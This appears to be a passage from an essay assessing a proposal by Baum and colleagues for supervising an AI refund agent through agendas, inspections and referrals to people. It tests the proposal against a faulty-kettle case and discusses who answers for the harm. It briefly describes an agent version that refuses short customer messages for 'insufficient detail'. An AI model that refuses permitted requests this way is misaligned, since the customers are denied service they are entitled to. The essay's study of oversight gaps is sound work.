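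- Reasons to ask a person: the photograph is unclear, or the same address has made three claims.

If a monthly inspection showed that version C often refuses short messages for "insufficient detail", the manager could strengthen the third item. A clerk who only approves payments would never see the problem, because refusals don't reach her.

This differs from an ordinary rulebook because the considerations can outweigh one another, and the system has to keep them as reasons rather than turn them into fixed rules. It also has to behave in ways people can understand and adopt revisions quickly. Baum and colleagues still allow for live intervention, since the agenda determines when the agent must hand a case to a person.

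The proposal is hardest to defend in a situation nobody foresaw. Suppose a batch of kettles has faulty wiring, and 30 customers report a burning smell over a month. Version C correctly refunds each customer £40 and closes each case. The photographs are clear and the addresses all differ, so nothing triggers a referral to a person, and one of the kettles later sets fire to a kitchen.

A clerk who approved those refunds might well have noticed the burning kettles, although her job was only to check the amounts. After the second or third, she would probably have told someone. People care about things at work that their instructions don't mention, and the shop loses some of that care when it moves its staff from approving refunds to writing agendas.

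Baum and colleagues could reply that an agenda may include broad considerations, such as customers' safety, so the agent doesn't need a specific rule about burning kettles. But the model would still have to recognise that a routine refund raises a safety question. They also suggest asking a person about novel cases, but the model would have to recognise that a case is novel, and each message looks like an ordinary complaint. An inspection at the end of the month could improve the agenda, but it would come after the fire.

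Their account is better at establishing who must answer for the harm. They hold that the person who sets the agenda owes those affected an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, and they call this "strict moral answerability". She deserves blame only if she can't justify or excuse what happened. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't answer for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the person who set the agenda had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against that *type* of harm.

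That reply depends on how broadly one describes the type. Every retailer has to guard against dangerous goods, so the manager had an earlier opportunity to take precautions if that is the type. But if the type is "a refund agent that hides a product fault by settling complaints efficiently", she may never have thought of it. With a broad enough description, there will nearly always have been an earlier opportunity. This may be acceptable if she owes only an explanation, but it would be a weak basis for making her pay for the kitchen. Baum and colleagues leave compensation as a separate question.

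They also acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. Their account covers one person supervising an agent, and they say it would need further work to cover an institution, such as the shop, or agents that negotiate with one another. They would postpone deploying any high-risk system that can't meet their conditions, and they think the record so far suggests that today's agents don't meet them.

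A less drastic option for a refund desk is to have someone read a random sample of conversations, including refusals and refunds that look correct. If 30 of the month's 1,000 conversations mentioned burning, a person who read 20 a week would have a 46% chance of seeing one in the first week and a 91% chance within four. The cost formula would never justify that reading, because none of the 30 refunds was wrong.
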